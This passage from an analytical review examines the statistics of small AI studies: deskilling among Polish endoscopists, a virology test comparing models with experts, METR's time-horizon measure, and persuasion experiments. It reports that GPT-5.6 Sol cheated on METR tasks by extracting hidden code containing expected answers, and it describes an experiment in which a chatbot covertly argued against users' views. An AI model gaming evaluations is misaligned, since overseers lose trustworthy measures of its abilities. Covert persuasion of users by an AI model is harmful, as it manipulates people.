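The main figures are correct, but two of the published confidence intervals for subgroups seem to have a wrong sign. The interval for the fall among the three surgeons is printed as −18.9 to −2.4 points, which would make the fall significant, but the counts give an upper end of +2.4. The interval for Centre 3 has the opposite error, which makes a significant fall look nonsignificant.

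### Why 1,443 procedures are not enough

The published interval for the overall fall, −10.5 to −1.6 points, was calculated as if all 1,443 procedures were independent. But AI can affect a procedure done without it only by changing the doctor, so the study has just one measurement of the effect per doctor, 19 in all, as METR's study has one per developer.

How much this matters depends on how differently the doctors responded. The standard error of the fall, based on procedures alone, is 2.3 points. If the true change varied between doctors with a standard deviation of 10 points, that would add 10/√19, or another 2.3 points. The two combine to

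√(2.3² + 2.3²) ≈ 3.2,

and the interval widens to between −12.4 and +0.3. More procedures by the same doctors would reduce only the first of the two terms. Budzyń and colleagues also fitted a regression that allowed each doctor a different starting rate, but it appears to assume that AI changed everyone's odds by the same factor.

The changes seem to have varied between doctors. Detection by the five women fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while detection by the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that isn't statistically significant. About two-thirds of the overall fall comes from the five women. There is no obvious reason why a doctor's sex should matter, and with so few women, the difference could easily be due to those individuals or where they worked.

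Budzyń and colleagues suggested that regression to the mean might explain the large falls at the centres that started high. A centre that scored high by chance in autumn will tend to score lower in winter even if nothing has changed. But centres that scored low by chance should then improve, and neither of the low-scoring centres did. Regression to the mean can explain some of the differences between centres, but it doesn't explain well why all four fell.

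### What else changed that winter

All four centres introduced the software within three weeks of each other. Anything else that changed at about the same time would have affected every doctor in the study, so even a sample of 1,900 doctors couldn't have separated its effect from the software's. The study needed comparison clinics that didn't use AI during the same months.

Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic procedures in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those done with AI. The later patients were slightly younger, more of them were men, and the reasons for their examinations differed. The reason is unknown for more than a third of patients in both periods.

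The recorded differences probably don't explain the fall. The share of men rose, which should have raised the detection rate. Patients were also younger, which should have lowered it, but their median age only fell from 62 to 59. Doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and 15% of younger ones, so the share of older patients would have had to drop by nearly 30 percentage points to lower the overall rate by six. After adjustment for age group and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. The fall could be due to differences nobody recorded, such as the health of the waiting-list patients or how long doctors spent looking.

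An earlier randomized trial had found that this device raised detection by about 20% in relative terms. If patients and doctors had stayed the same, the detection rate in procedures with AI should have been around 34%. It was 25.3%, lower than the doctors' rate before they had the device. Either the device helped much less than in the trial, or something was lowering detection even when it was on. A different mix of patients could have done that, and so could doctors becoming less careful in general.

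Budzyń and colleagues defended their design by arguing that the doctors, who averaged more than 27 years of experience, were unlikely to change in skill over such a short period. This is reasonable, but it also makes it harder to believe that AI eroded their skills within three months. A lapse of attention is more plausible and closer to the mechanism the team proposed, in which doctors who expect help become less motivated and less focused.

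The study supports the claim that unassisted detection fell at these centres after they introduced AI, and is a good reason to test whether AI was the cause. It doesn't show that patients were harmed. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was almost the same in both periods, and doctors found six cancers before and eight afterwards.

### From "might reduce" to "reduced"

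*AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy*, a review from February 2025, cited the Polish result six months before the paper was published. The review reported a fall to 22.1% and a p-value of 0.006, while the published paper reported 22.4% and 0.0089. The difference is small, but other researchers were already using the result before anyone could read the paper's list of limitations.

When the paper came out in August, its summary concluded that exposure to AI "might reduce" detection. The headline of Digital Health's article, *AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in health professionals*, was also cautious, but the article's first sentence stated that routine use of AI had reduced health professionals' abilities. The article also gave the fall as 20%, the relative figure, which sounds bigger than the absolute fall of six percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues had also left out the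 "might" in the first sentence of their discussion.

### When the software goes away

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimeters, a slightly different outcome from the one in the Polish study. Yuichi Mori was an author of both studies.

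Among the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after its removal. The odds ratio was 0.93, and its 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12 excludes a lasting decline as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69. Three of the six got worse and three got better. The seven less experienced doctors improved while they had AI, but after its removal their rate was not significantly different from where it started.

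This is reassuring, but the sample was even smaller, at six doctors rather than 19, and everyone again went through the phases in the same order. The less experienced doctors took about two years to complete the phases, long enough for ordinary learning to hide a loss of skill. Three of them did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

Both studies could also be right. Budzyń and colleagues tested doctors who were still using AI on other days. Pedersen and colleagues, who tested doctors after the AI had been removed, suggest that any decline may disappear once doctors stop using the software. That would be good news about skills, but less so for hospitals that plan to keep using AI and need their doctors to manage when it isn't available.

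Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held steady after the software was introduced. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a reassuring signal. Three years is again long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons. In October 2026, the review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one.

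Budzyń and colleagues called for randomized crossover trials. Hospital groups about to buy the software could also randomly choose which clinics get it first. The clinics still waiting would then show what happens to detection over the same months without AI.

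## Comparing AI models with small groups of human experts

Most of the studies so far look at how AI affects the people who use it. It is cheaper to give a model and some experts the same test and compare their scores, and a higher score for the model often leads to headlines that AI "outperforms experts". Whether that is true depends on the human baseline as much as on the model. Testing ten specialists gives only a rough estimate of how well specialists perform, however many questions they answer. The number of questions matters too. Even with a thousand specialists, a ten-question test would be inadequate, because a different ten questions might have put the humans ahead.

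Who should be in the human group depends on what the study measures. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing AI with a large, representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, given the same instructions and tools as the model. That makes sense for measuring how close AI is to ordinary human ability. But biosecurity researchers want to know whether a model can stand in for specialists, so they have to recruit specialists, who are few and busy.

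### The virology test

The best-known comparison of this kind uses the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published in 2025. Each question describes a laboratory experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* says the team recruited virologists by email and at a scientific conference. The 68 who contributed wrote more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. After review, editing and tests on non-experts, 322 questions remained, of which 221 include an image.

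Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own sub-areas, according to the announcement *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%.

Matching questions to sub-areas is fair to the experts, since few virologists know every branch of their field, but it means that each expert answers only part of the test. The experts' average and o3's average therefore cover different mixtures of questions. A better comparison scores o3 and each expert on the questions that expert answered, and o3 beat 94% of the experts on this measure.

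Chance is unlikely to explain the gap of nearly 22 points between o3 and the experts. On 322 questions, o3's score has a standard error of about 2.8 points. For chance to explain the rest of the gap, the experts' average would have to be no more precise than an average of about 15 independent answers. There were at least 16 experts, because no share of a smaller group rounds to 94%.

The finding that o3 outperformed 94% of the virologists is less certain than the gap in scores. If 94% meant 15 out of 16 virologists, the 95% confidence interval for the share of similar virologists whom o3 would outperform would run from 70% to almost 100%. If it meant 47 out of 50, the interval would run from 83% to 99%. Each comparison also covers only the questions that one expert answered, so some of the results are due to luck.

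### Questions chosen because people get them wrong

Filtering a test for difficulty can lower the human score without lowering the model's. Suppose people have an 80% chance of answering half of the questions correctly and a 20% chance on the other half, while a model has a 50% chance on every question. People and model tie at 50%. The designers now show each question to one human tester and drop the ones the tester gets right. A fifth of the easier half survives, along with four-fifths of the harder half, so people now average

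0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 20% = 32%.

The model still scores 50%, and it appears to outperform people by 18 points although nobody's ability has changed.

The distortion in the VCT is probably smaller, because the testers were non-experts and may find different questions easy than experts do. Filtering can also favor people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) points out that some well-known tests are biased against AI because their designers kept questions that the best models of the time had failed.

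SecureBio had good reasons for making the test hard. According to TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a web page that tracks models' scores, the test is meant to cover knowledge that matters for competent laboratory work and is difficult to find by searching the web. A model adds little danger by answering questions that a beginner could answer with a search engine. But because the questions are unusually hard, the 22.1% score doesn't measure how often virologists are right about virology in general.

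The experts' low score also makes the comparison depend more on the answer key. When two good virologists would give different answers, a model can gain points by agreeing with whoever wrote the question. The designers reduced this risk by having other experts review the questions, but the baseline experts still gave answers that differed from the key most of the time.

Later models have scored higher. TakeoverBench lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 48%, though a lead of four points over o3 on 322 questions could be chance. In 2026 SecureBio reported that an unreleased model had outscored every other model it had tested on the VCT. On two of SecureBio's other biology tests, two older models refused between 35% and 90% of the questions and did better on the ones they answered. A model's score on only the questions it answered isn't comparable with the score of an expert who had to answer all of them.

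Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, ran 27 models ten times each on eight tests and found that o3 did twice as well as expert virologists on the VCT's text-only questions. Repeating the runs averages out a model's inconsistency, but this part of the VCT still has only 101 questions.

### What a higher score says about risk

AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* used the result to argue that AI is spreading dangerous expertise. OpenAI's o1 had scored about 87% on an older test of theoretical knowledge, against an expert baseline of 60%, but it was unclear whether this knowledge was useful in practice. The article suggested that the VCT resolves this doubt because its questions are about laboratory work.

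The 2025 laboratory trial is a reason to keep some small human studies. AI helped novices in Zhang and colleagues' study with written biology problems, but in the laboratory trial, participants who could use o3 completed the core tasks no more often than the control group.

Ho and Berg considered the VCT much more informative than the other public biology tests. But they argued that although a model that does badly on such tests probably adds little risk, one that does well may or may not add much.

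### Using people to time the tasks

METR's time horizons use people to measure how hard a task is. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR uses the time they take as the measure of difficulty. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it is predicted to complete half the time. The prediction comes from fitting the curve

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the model's chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%.

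Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and reached around 110 minutes with o3. Their chart of this trend became one of the most influential pictures of AI progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) write in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that it helped spur calls to slow AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders.

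The original paper used 170 tasks and more than 800 timed human attempts, which totaled 2,529 hours of work. But 249 of those attempts were on tasks that take seconds. On the longer tasks, people succeeded 286 times, and for 21 tasks the researchers estimated the time instead of measuring it. METR later expanded the suite to 228 tasks. Nguyen and Fithian report that a typical task had about four human attempts, and that METR used an expert's estimate for 29% of tasks, or about 66, because it had no valid timing for them.

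Four attempts give only a rough measure of how long a task takes. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) calculated that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and 80% of the estimates within a factor of four. Averaging four successful attempts narrows the range for attempts to a factor of about 1.6.

METR also counted only successful attempts when it timed people, and on the longest tasks they often succeeded less than half the time. People who finish a task are probably faster than those who don't, so the recorded times for long tasks may be too short. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to the people, the human time horizon was about an hour and a half, although METR paid participants for up to eight hours per task. The pay scheme had rewarded people for giving up early and moving on to another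 task, so Kwa and colleagues didn't conclude that o3 had already outperformed skilled professionals, even though it had by that measure.

Familiarity with the work also makes a large difference to how long people take. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers on issues from one of METR's own software projects. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

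### Fourteen tasks

In 2025 the horizons of the best models were mostly between one and four hours. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that only 14 of METR's tasks were in that range.

If a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 14 tasks, the standard error of its success rate is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 14) ≈ 0.13,

or 13 percentage points. A model that solves seven of the 14 could have a true success rate on such tasks anywhere from 23% to 77%. The critique also noted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved none of the tasks between two and four hours long, of which there were only six. Zero out of six is compatible with a true rate of up to 39%.

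METR runs each model about eight times per task, but this helps less than it seems to. On tasks of roughly an hour and a half to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If the mixed third averages 50%, the correlation between runs on the same task is about 0.67. Eight runs on 14 tasks give 112 results, which then carry about as much information as

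112 / (1 + 7 × 0.67) ≈ 20

independent ones. METR's published confidence intervals do allow for the small number of tasks, and they are wide. For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours.

Small differences in the number of tasks solved also produce large differences in the horizon. A commenter on the critique noted that GPT-5 scored about 70% on the whole suite and Opus 4.5 about 75%, yet Opus 4.5's horizon was roughly twice as long. With 170 equally weighted tasks, five percentage points is eight or nine tasks.

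According to the critique, a company could also lengthen its model's horizon without making the model much better at anything else, because descriptions of the tasks were public and many tasks involved cybersecurity contests or machine learning, areas in which AI companies were already training their models. Another concern in the critique was that METR's choice of curve may have made exponential growth almost inevitable.

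A METR employee, replying in a personal capacity, fitted a different curve and still got exponential growth. One of the original paper's authors agreed that the limited number and range of tasks were among the main reasons people overrate the measure. In reply to another critique, *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, someone speaking for METR called the shortage of long tasks a "real problem", but said that the differences between models were generally significant despite the wide intervals.

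That defense holds for comparisons between models. If the suite contains tasks that are easy for AI, every model's horizon will be too long, but the comparison between models will be much less affected. The growth rate is also less affected, for the same reason. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data with more realistic uncertainty about the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every four months, an error of that size would shift the date at which models reach a given horizon by about five months.

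An error that grows with the length of the task would be more serious. ErnestScribbler couldn't check whether METR had given the hardest tasks to its strongest people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could change the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian didn't dispute the exponential growth, but they found that tasks that take people half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

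### When models outgrow the tasks

By early 2026 the best models were near the upper limit of what METR's task suite could measure. The suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reported that only five of its 228 tasks took 16 hours or more. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

METR's results had become very sensitive to analysis choices that barely matter in the middle of the range. Its standard analysis gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 12 hours, but leaving out the publicly available tasks cut this to about seven. Most of the difference came from a few machine-learning tasks where the model had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks.

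In June, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on some tasks, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. When METR counted those attempts as failures, as it usually does, it estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours, and discarding them left no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

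| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% time horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out public tasks | Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to about 7 | METR |
| Pretend the model never fails a task under 15 minutes | Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to 9 | METR |
| Cap human times at 8 hours | Recent models fall by 10% to 15% | METR |
| Correct for random error in human times | The best models fall by perhaps 30%, with 0% to 60% possible | METR |
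| Take failed human attempts into account | Horizons rise by 28% to 47% | ErnestScribbler |
| Count cheating as success | GPT-5.6 Sol rises from 11.3 hours to over 270 | METR |

The model in the second row gets a shorter horizon even though it does better on easy tasks, because METR fits one curve to all the tasks. Without the odd failures on easy tasks, the curve can fall more steeply and then crosses 50% sooner.

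METR released a new version of its time horizon measure on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

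Human timings are hard to get for tasks that long. Having four people complete each of fifty 40-hour tasks would take 8,000 hours, more than three times the human work that went into the original paper, even if nobody failed. Estimates take much less work, but METR found in its own analysis that they were less accurate than timings.

Grading is again a problem with open-ended tasks. METR had models design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both results suggest that models are weaker when answers can't be checked automatically, though other researchers might have judged the tests differently than METR's staff did.

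Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's horizons with data from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of this gap may come from differences in the people used to measure task length. METR's contractors were 5 to 18 times slower than project maintainers, so if the companies measured tasks by how long their own experienced staff would take, adjusting for this would reduce the gap to a factor of roughly two to eight. That adjustment is very uncertain, because METR compared contractors and maintainers on only a handful of issues from a single project.

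## What the cases share and where they differ

Most of the studies in the earlier sections were small, and few research teams publicly registered their study plans or measured how closely their graders agreed. The first table compares the designs. It counts independent units, so a group of participants that wrote one plan together counts once, as does a developer who finished 20 tasks.

| Study | Independent units per condition | Control group | Scoring and reported agreement | Pre-registration |
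|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT classroom exercise, 2023 | 3 groups, one condition | None | The groups' own reports | No |
| RAND, 2024 | 4 teams | Internet only | 8 experts, no agreement coefficient | None known |
| OpenAI, 2024 | About 25 people | Internet only | 1 expert, confirmed by a second, no measure of agreement | None known |
| Anthropic's Opus 4 trial, 2025 | 8 to 10 people | Internet only | Deloitte, no measure of agreement | None known |
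| Laboratory trial, 2025 | 76 and 77 people | Internet only | Instruments, blinded staff | Yes |
| METR, 2025 | 16 developers, each in both | Same developers without AI | Developers' own timing, checked against recordings | None known |
| Essay study, 2025 | 18 people, about 9 in the last session | Search engine, no tools | EEG, two teachers and an AI judge | None known |
| Polish endoscopists, 2025 | 19 doctors, before and after | None over the same months | Growths the doctors found | None known |
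| Virology test, 2025 | At least 16 experts | Human baseline | Answer key that other experts reviewed | None known |

The second table shows what each study found and what became of the finding.

| Study | Direction of the result | Main policy or press use | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT classroom exercise | Chatbots gave worrying information | Policy papers on open models, a Senate bill's press release | Few novices finished the laboratory trial's core tasks |
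| RAND | Slightly worse plans with AI, not significant | Reassurance from a commission's staff and a think tank | Large gain in Anthropic's trial of a newer model |
| OpenAI | Higher accuracy with AI, not significant after correction | Reassuring headlines | Large gain in Anthropic's trial of a newer model |
| Anthropic's Opus 4 trial | Much higher scores with AI | Stricter safeguards for Opus 4 | Higher scores again with a 2026 model, on another task |
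| Laboratory trial | No significant difference | Argument that test scores had overstated the risk | No known repeat with newer models |
| METR | Slower with AI | Doubts about AI's economic value | Follow-up suggests a speedup, but its data are unreliable |
| Essay study | Weaker connectivity and recall with AI | Headlines about harm to thinking | No known replication |
| Polish endoscopists | Lower detection without AI after its introduction | Headlines about lost skills | No significant fall among six experienced Norwegian doctors |
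| Virology test | Model ahead of experts | Warnings that AI spreads expertise | Higher scores from newer models |

### Low power cuts both ways

To have an 80% chance of a significant result, RAND's study needed an effect of about 2.4 standard deviations. Anthropic's Opus 4 trial needed about 1.3, and OpenAI's needed about 0.8 even before its correction for multiple tests. The laboratory trial was much larger, but it had so few successes that AI would have had to roughly triple the success rate.

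Because the samples are small, RAND's and OpenAI's null results offer little reassurance, and the differences in the essay study are probably overstated. A reader who dismisses the MIT exercise because it had three groups can't consistently rely on the RAND study, which had four teams per arm.

Ratios were especially uncertain. Anthropic's Opus 4 trial and the laboratory trial both estimated the difference between their arms much more precisely than the ratio, because each control group's result was low and imprecise.

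### How scoring rules moved results

RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran a planning trial, and none published an inter-rater reliability coefficient. Scoring rules also mattered, including RAND's formal discussion between graders, OpenAI's treatment of early mistakes and Anthropic's later change to its threshold.

Instruments remove disagreement between graders, but someone still has to decide what counts as success. For each task in the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues registered an easier milestone as well as the full criterion. The AI arm did worse at molecular cloning and better at virus production by the full criterion, but better at cloning and slightly worse at virus production by the milestone. The full-criterion differences were small enough to be chance, so their direction meant little. A team that had registered only one criterion could legitimately have reported either pattern,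 depending on which criterion it chose.

### Worst cases and typical cases

OpenAI's experts, Anthropic's participants and the AI arm of the laboratory trial all used models without the usual safeguards. Hong and colleagues also trained everyone in using language models and chose models that had scored well on biology tests. These choices make sense for studying what a determined person could achieve with the best available help, but they don't show what happens when an ordinary person uses an ordinary chatbot. RAND's teams, whose models often refused to answer, worked in conditions closer to ordinary use.

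Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with researchers, seven aimed at least partly to assess worst-case misuse. One interviewee complained that people confuse two questions: how well users can do a task with AI today, and how well they would do it a few years after a model's release, once they had learned to use it. Another said that a complete novice might gain little from AI now but succeed after six months of learning about the tools. Training participants brings a study closer to testing experienced users, but a four-hour course gives them far less experience than six months of learning would.

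A trial can also be a worst case in some respects but not in others. Participants in the laboratory trial had strong models and a fully equipped laboratory, but they were not allowed to study the tasks outside their sessions or ask anyone online for help, both of which a real attacker could do. Comparing averages is also an awkward way to study the worst case, because the danger comes mainly from the few most capable people, and an arm of ten may not include any of them.

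An experiment on political persuasion shows how much the choice can matter. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three arms. People in the first arm used a chatbot that, over eight weeks, quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Those in the second used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them. Those in the third used only the unmodified chatbot.

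Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. If the arms were equal in size, the margin of error is about 0.09 standard deviations by a simple calculation. The stealth effect could therefore be zero, but even at the top of its range it would be about a third of the open conversation's effect.

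Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies because they assign people to overtly persuasive conversations, and a chatbot can't force anyone into one. Their argument is fair for everyday use, but the small effect may partly reflect how rarely people discuss economic policy with a chatbot, and the study covered only one policy. A campaign that persuaded voters to start a conversation would be closer to the 21-point condition.

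### Selection that readers can't see

Readers can allow for a choice such as removing safeguards, because the researchers state it. They can't allow for attempts they never hear about. Suppose a tool has no effect, and a team tests it in five separate trials with ten people per arm, changing the prompt each time. On average, the best of the five will show a benefit of

1.16 × √(2/10) ≈ 0.52 standard deviations,

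where 1.16 is the average lead, in standard errors, of the highest of five random results. If the team reports only that trial, a useless tool will appear to have a medium-sized effect. Kelly and colleagues list the choice of model, the wording of prompts, the preparation of the data and the analysis as places where such selection can go unnoticed.

A team can try several versions and pick the best, as long as it then tests the winner on new data. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested whether the most persuasive members of the public could match AI. They held a tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the top tenth to the main experiment. In new conversations during that experiment, these winners moved opinions by 7.2 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 4.7 for workers chosen at random. Luck in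 the tournament can't have inflated the 7.2, because that figure comes only from the new conversations.

The same study shows how selective reporting could mislead. Hackenburg and colleagues calculated 318 estimates for individual human persuaders. Three of them beat the AI average by a nominally significant margin, when chance alone could have produced about 16. Someone who reported only those three could have claimed that some people are more persuasive than AI.

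Nothing suggests that any team in the tables hid failed attempts, but without a public plan, readers have to take a team's word for what else it tried.

Whole studies can also go unpublished. Of the 16 that Paskov and colleagues discussed, nine were published and four were under review. The researchers didn't expect to publish the other three, for commercial or security reasons. The public record understates the risk if the withheld studies had alarming results, and overstates it if they mostly had null results.

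### Repeating a study after the model has gone

Researchers can easily repeat the virology test by giving the same questions to a new model. To repeat a trial with people, they have to recruit and pay a new group, and by then the model has usually changed. One of Paskov's interviewees noticed that the same model was refusing more requests while the team was still planning its study, and could no longer get the earlier version. Another pointed out that even the same participants would perform differently six months later because they would have more practice with AI.

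The studies in the tables that come closest to replications each changed something important. Anthropic's virology trials used a new model each time, though participants with Claude consistently scored higher than the controls. METR's follow-up used newer tools, and its results pointed in the opposite direction from those of its first trial. The Norwegian colonoscopy study didn't find the decline seen in the Polish study, but it tested doctors only after they had lost access to AI.

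This problem also arises outside AI research. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner et al., 2026) says that, strictly speaking, there is no such thing as an exact replication. Its example is a 2009 study that showed Americans material about President Obama. A team repeating the study today must decide whether to use Obama again or the current president, and the answer depends on what the original study was about. Similarly, a team repeating OpenAI's trial would have to decide whether the claim was about GPT-4 or the best model available.

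Tyner and colleagues tried to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. The replications produced a significant result with the same pattern for 55% of the claims, or 49% when each paper counted equally. In about 10% of papers, the new result was significant but had a conflicting pattern. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. In a trial with two equal arms, detecting the smaller correlation with 80% power takes about 390 people per arm, compared with about 60 for the larger one.

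The success rate also depends on the definition of success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions and got rates from 29% to 75%.

The figure of one half is a reasonable warning about significant results such as METR's slowdown or the fall in detection in Poland. It isn't the probability that either result is true, since neither comes from the population of papers that Tyner and colleagues sampled. It also has little bearing on RAND's and OpenAI's null results, because their project selected only positive claims.

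Checking a study's existing data takes fewer resources than repeating the study, and is often worthwhile. Kelly and colleagues cite research in which only about a third of reanalyses closely matched the original results, and other work that found serious coding errors in about a quarter of articles in fields that require researchers to share data and code. The cases here contain slips too, such as the two confidence intervals in the Polish paper that seem to have a wrong sign.

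### Persuasion trials with thousands of people

Research on AI and political persuasion, by contrast, had a large study by spring 2024. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* had 25,982 participants, who read messages by 24 language models or by people. Such trials are cheap because participants report their own opinions, so researchers don't have to grade plans or equip a laboratory. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants about £12 an hour for conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, or about £3 each, while the laboratory trial cost more than $12,000 per participant.

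The early evidence suggested that AI was about as persuasive as people. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found an average difference of 0.02 standard deviations. The results varied a lot between studies. A statistical model that included the type of AI, the format and the subject explained 82% of that variation, but it used only 12 estimates, and a model with several factors can fit so few points partly by chance.

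That search ended in May 2025, and most of the studies it found had tested GPT-3 or GPT-4. In newer experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 6,923 people discussed British policies or a charity with an AI or a person. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics and had cash incentives and weeks to prepare. AI still moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1). With that precision, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about two points.

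The group of 56 debaters is small, like the expert groups in many of the other comparisons, but its size matters less here because skilled persuaders differed little from each other. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the standard deviation between persuaders at about 0.7 points. With 56 debaters, that adds only 0.7/√56, or about 0.1 points, to the standard error. Group size would matter far more in a field where individuals differ widely. Salespeople or politicians might still do better than debaters.

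The AI's advantage came largely from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' pace and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. This result, too, depends on the test conditions. Unlimited speed is realistic for online chat, but the tie suggests that the AI's lead may not carry over to a face-to-face argument.

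Large samples didn't remove the problem with ratios either. In the charity experiment, AI was "more than 3x" as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate part of a £1 bonus. AI raised donations by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers by 6.6, but the interval for the fundraisers runs from 1.5 to 11.6. If the gap between them stays at 14.7 pence, the ratio could be from about 2 to 11. The gap is estimated much more precisely, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1 pence.

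### Which early conclusions survived

The conclusion that AI only matches human persuaders did not hold for better models, at least in text conversations. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, also found that new models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, contrary to earlier research. Their two experiments had 19,145 participants, and results differed between companies' models, so the findings of even a very large trial of one model may not hold for another.

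The finding that these conversations have some lasting effect has held up, though the effect fades. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In a follow-up they hadn't pre-registered, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months and found that AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable.

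Whether AI is changing many votes is a separate question. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argued that the persuasiveness AI shows in studies has not carried over to the real world. The experiment by Velez and colleagues, published eight days later, supports that view for everyday chatbot use. But elections have no control group, so a shift of a point or two would be hard to notice, and a lack of visible effects is weak evidence that there are none.

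Among the studies in the tables, narrow claims have held up best. Newer models still outperform experts on virology questions. RAND's null result and METR's finding of a slowdown may have been accurate for the tools of their time, but neither describes current tools. The deskilling claims remain unsettled. No published laboratory trial as large as the 2025 trial has tested the MIT exercise's forecast with the models of late 2026.

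## How far a small study should change an estimate of risk

AI companies and governments have to decide on safeguards using the studies they have, because delaying the decision is also a choice. People who have read the same studies reach very different conclusions, partly because they disagree about how worrying the results are and partly because they disagree about how much proof a safety rule needs.

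### How much proof a rule needs

Peppin and colleagues reviewed the evidence that was public in 2024 and concluded that it didn't support popular fears about AI and biological weapons. Getting information is only an early step toward a weapon, and they knew of no experiment that connected better access to information with success at the later steps. They wanted researchers to analyze all the steps, and policymakers to support better experiments instead of mandating tests of doubtful validity. They also wrote that dismissing the risk "would be irresponsible".

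*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes several people who apply a similar standard to AI law in general. Governor Gavin Newsom called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science" when he vetoed a California AI safety bill. Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers wrote in 2024 that the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers commit themselves heavily. A costly rule does harm if the danger it addresses doesn't exist.

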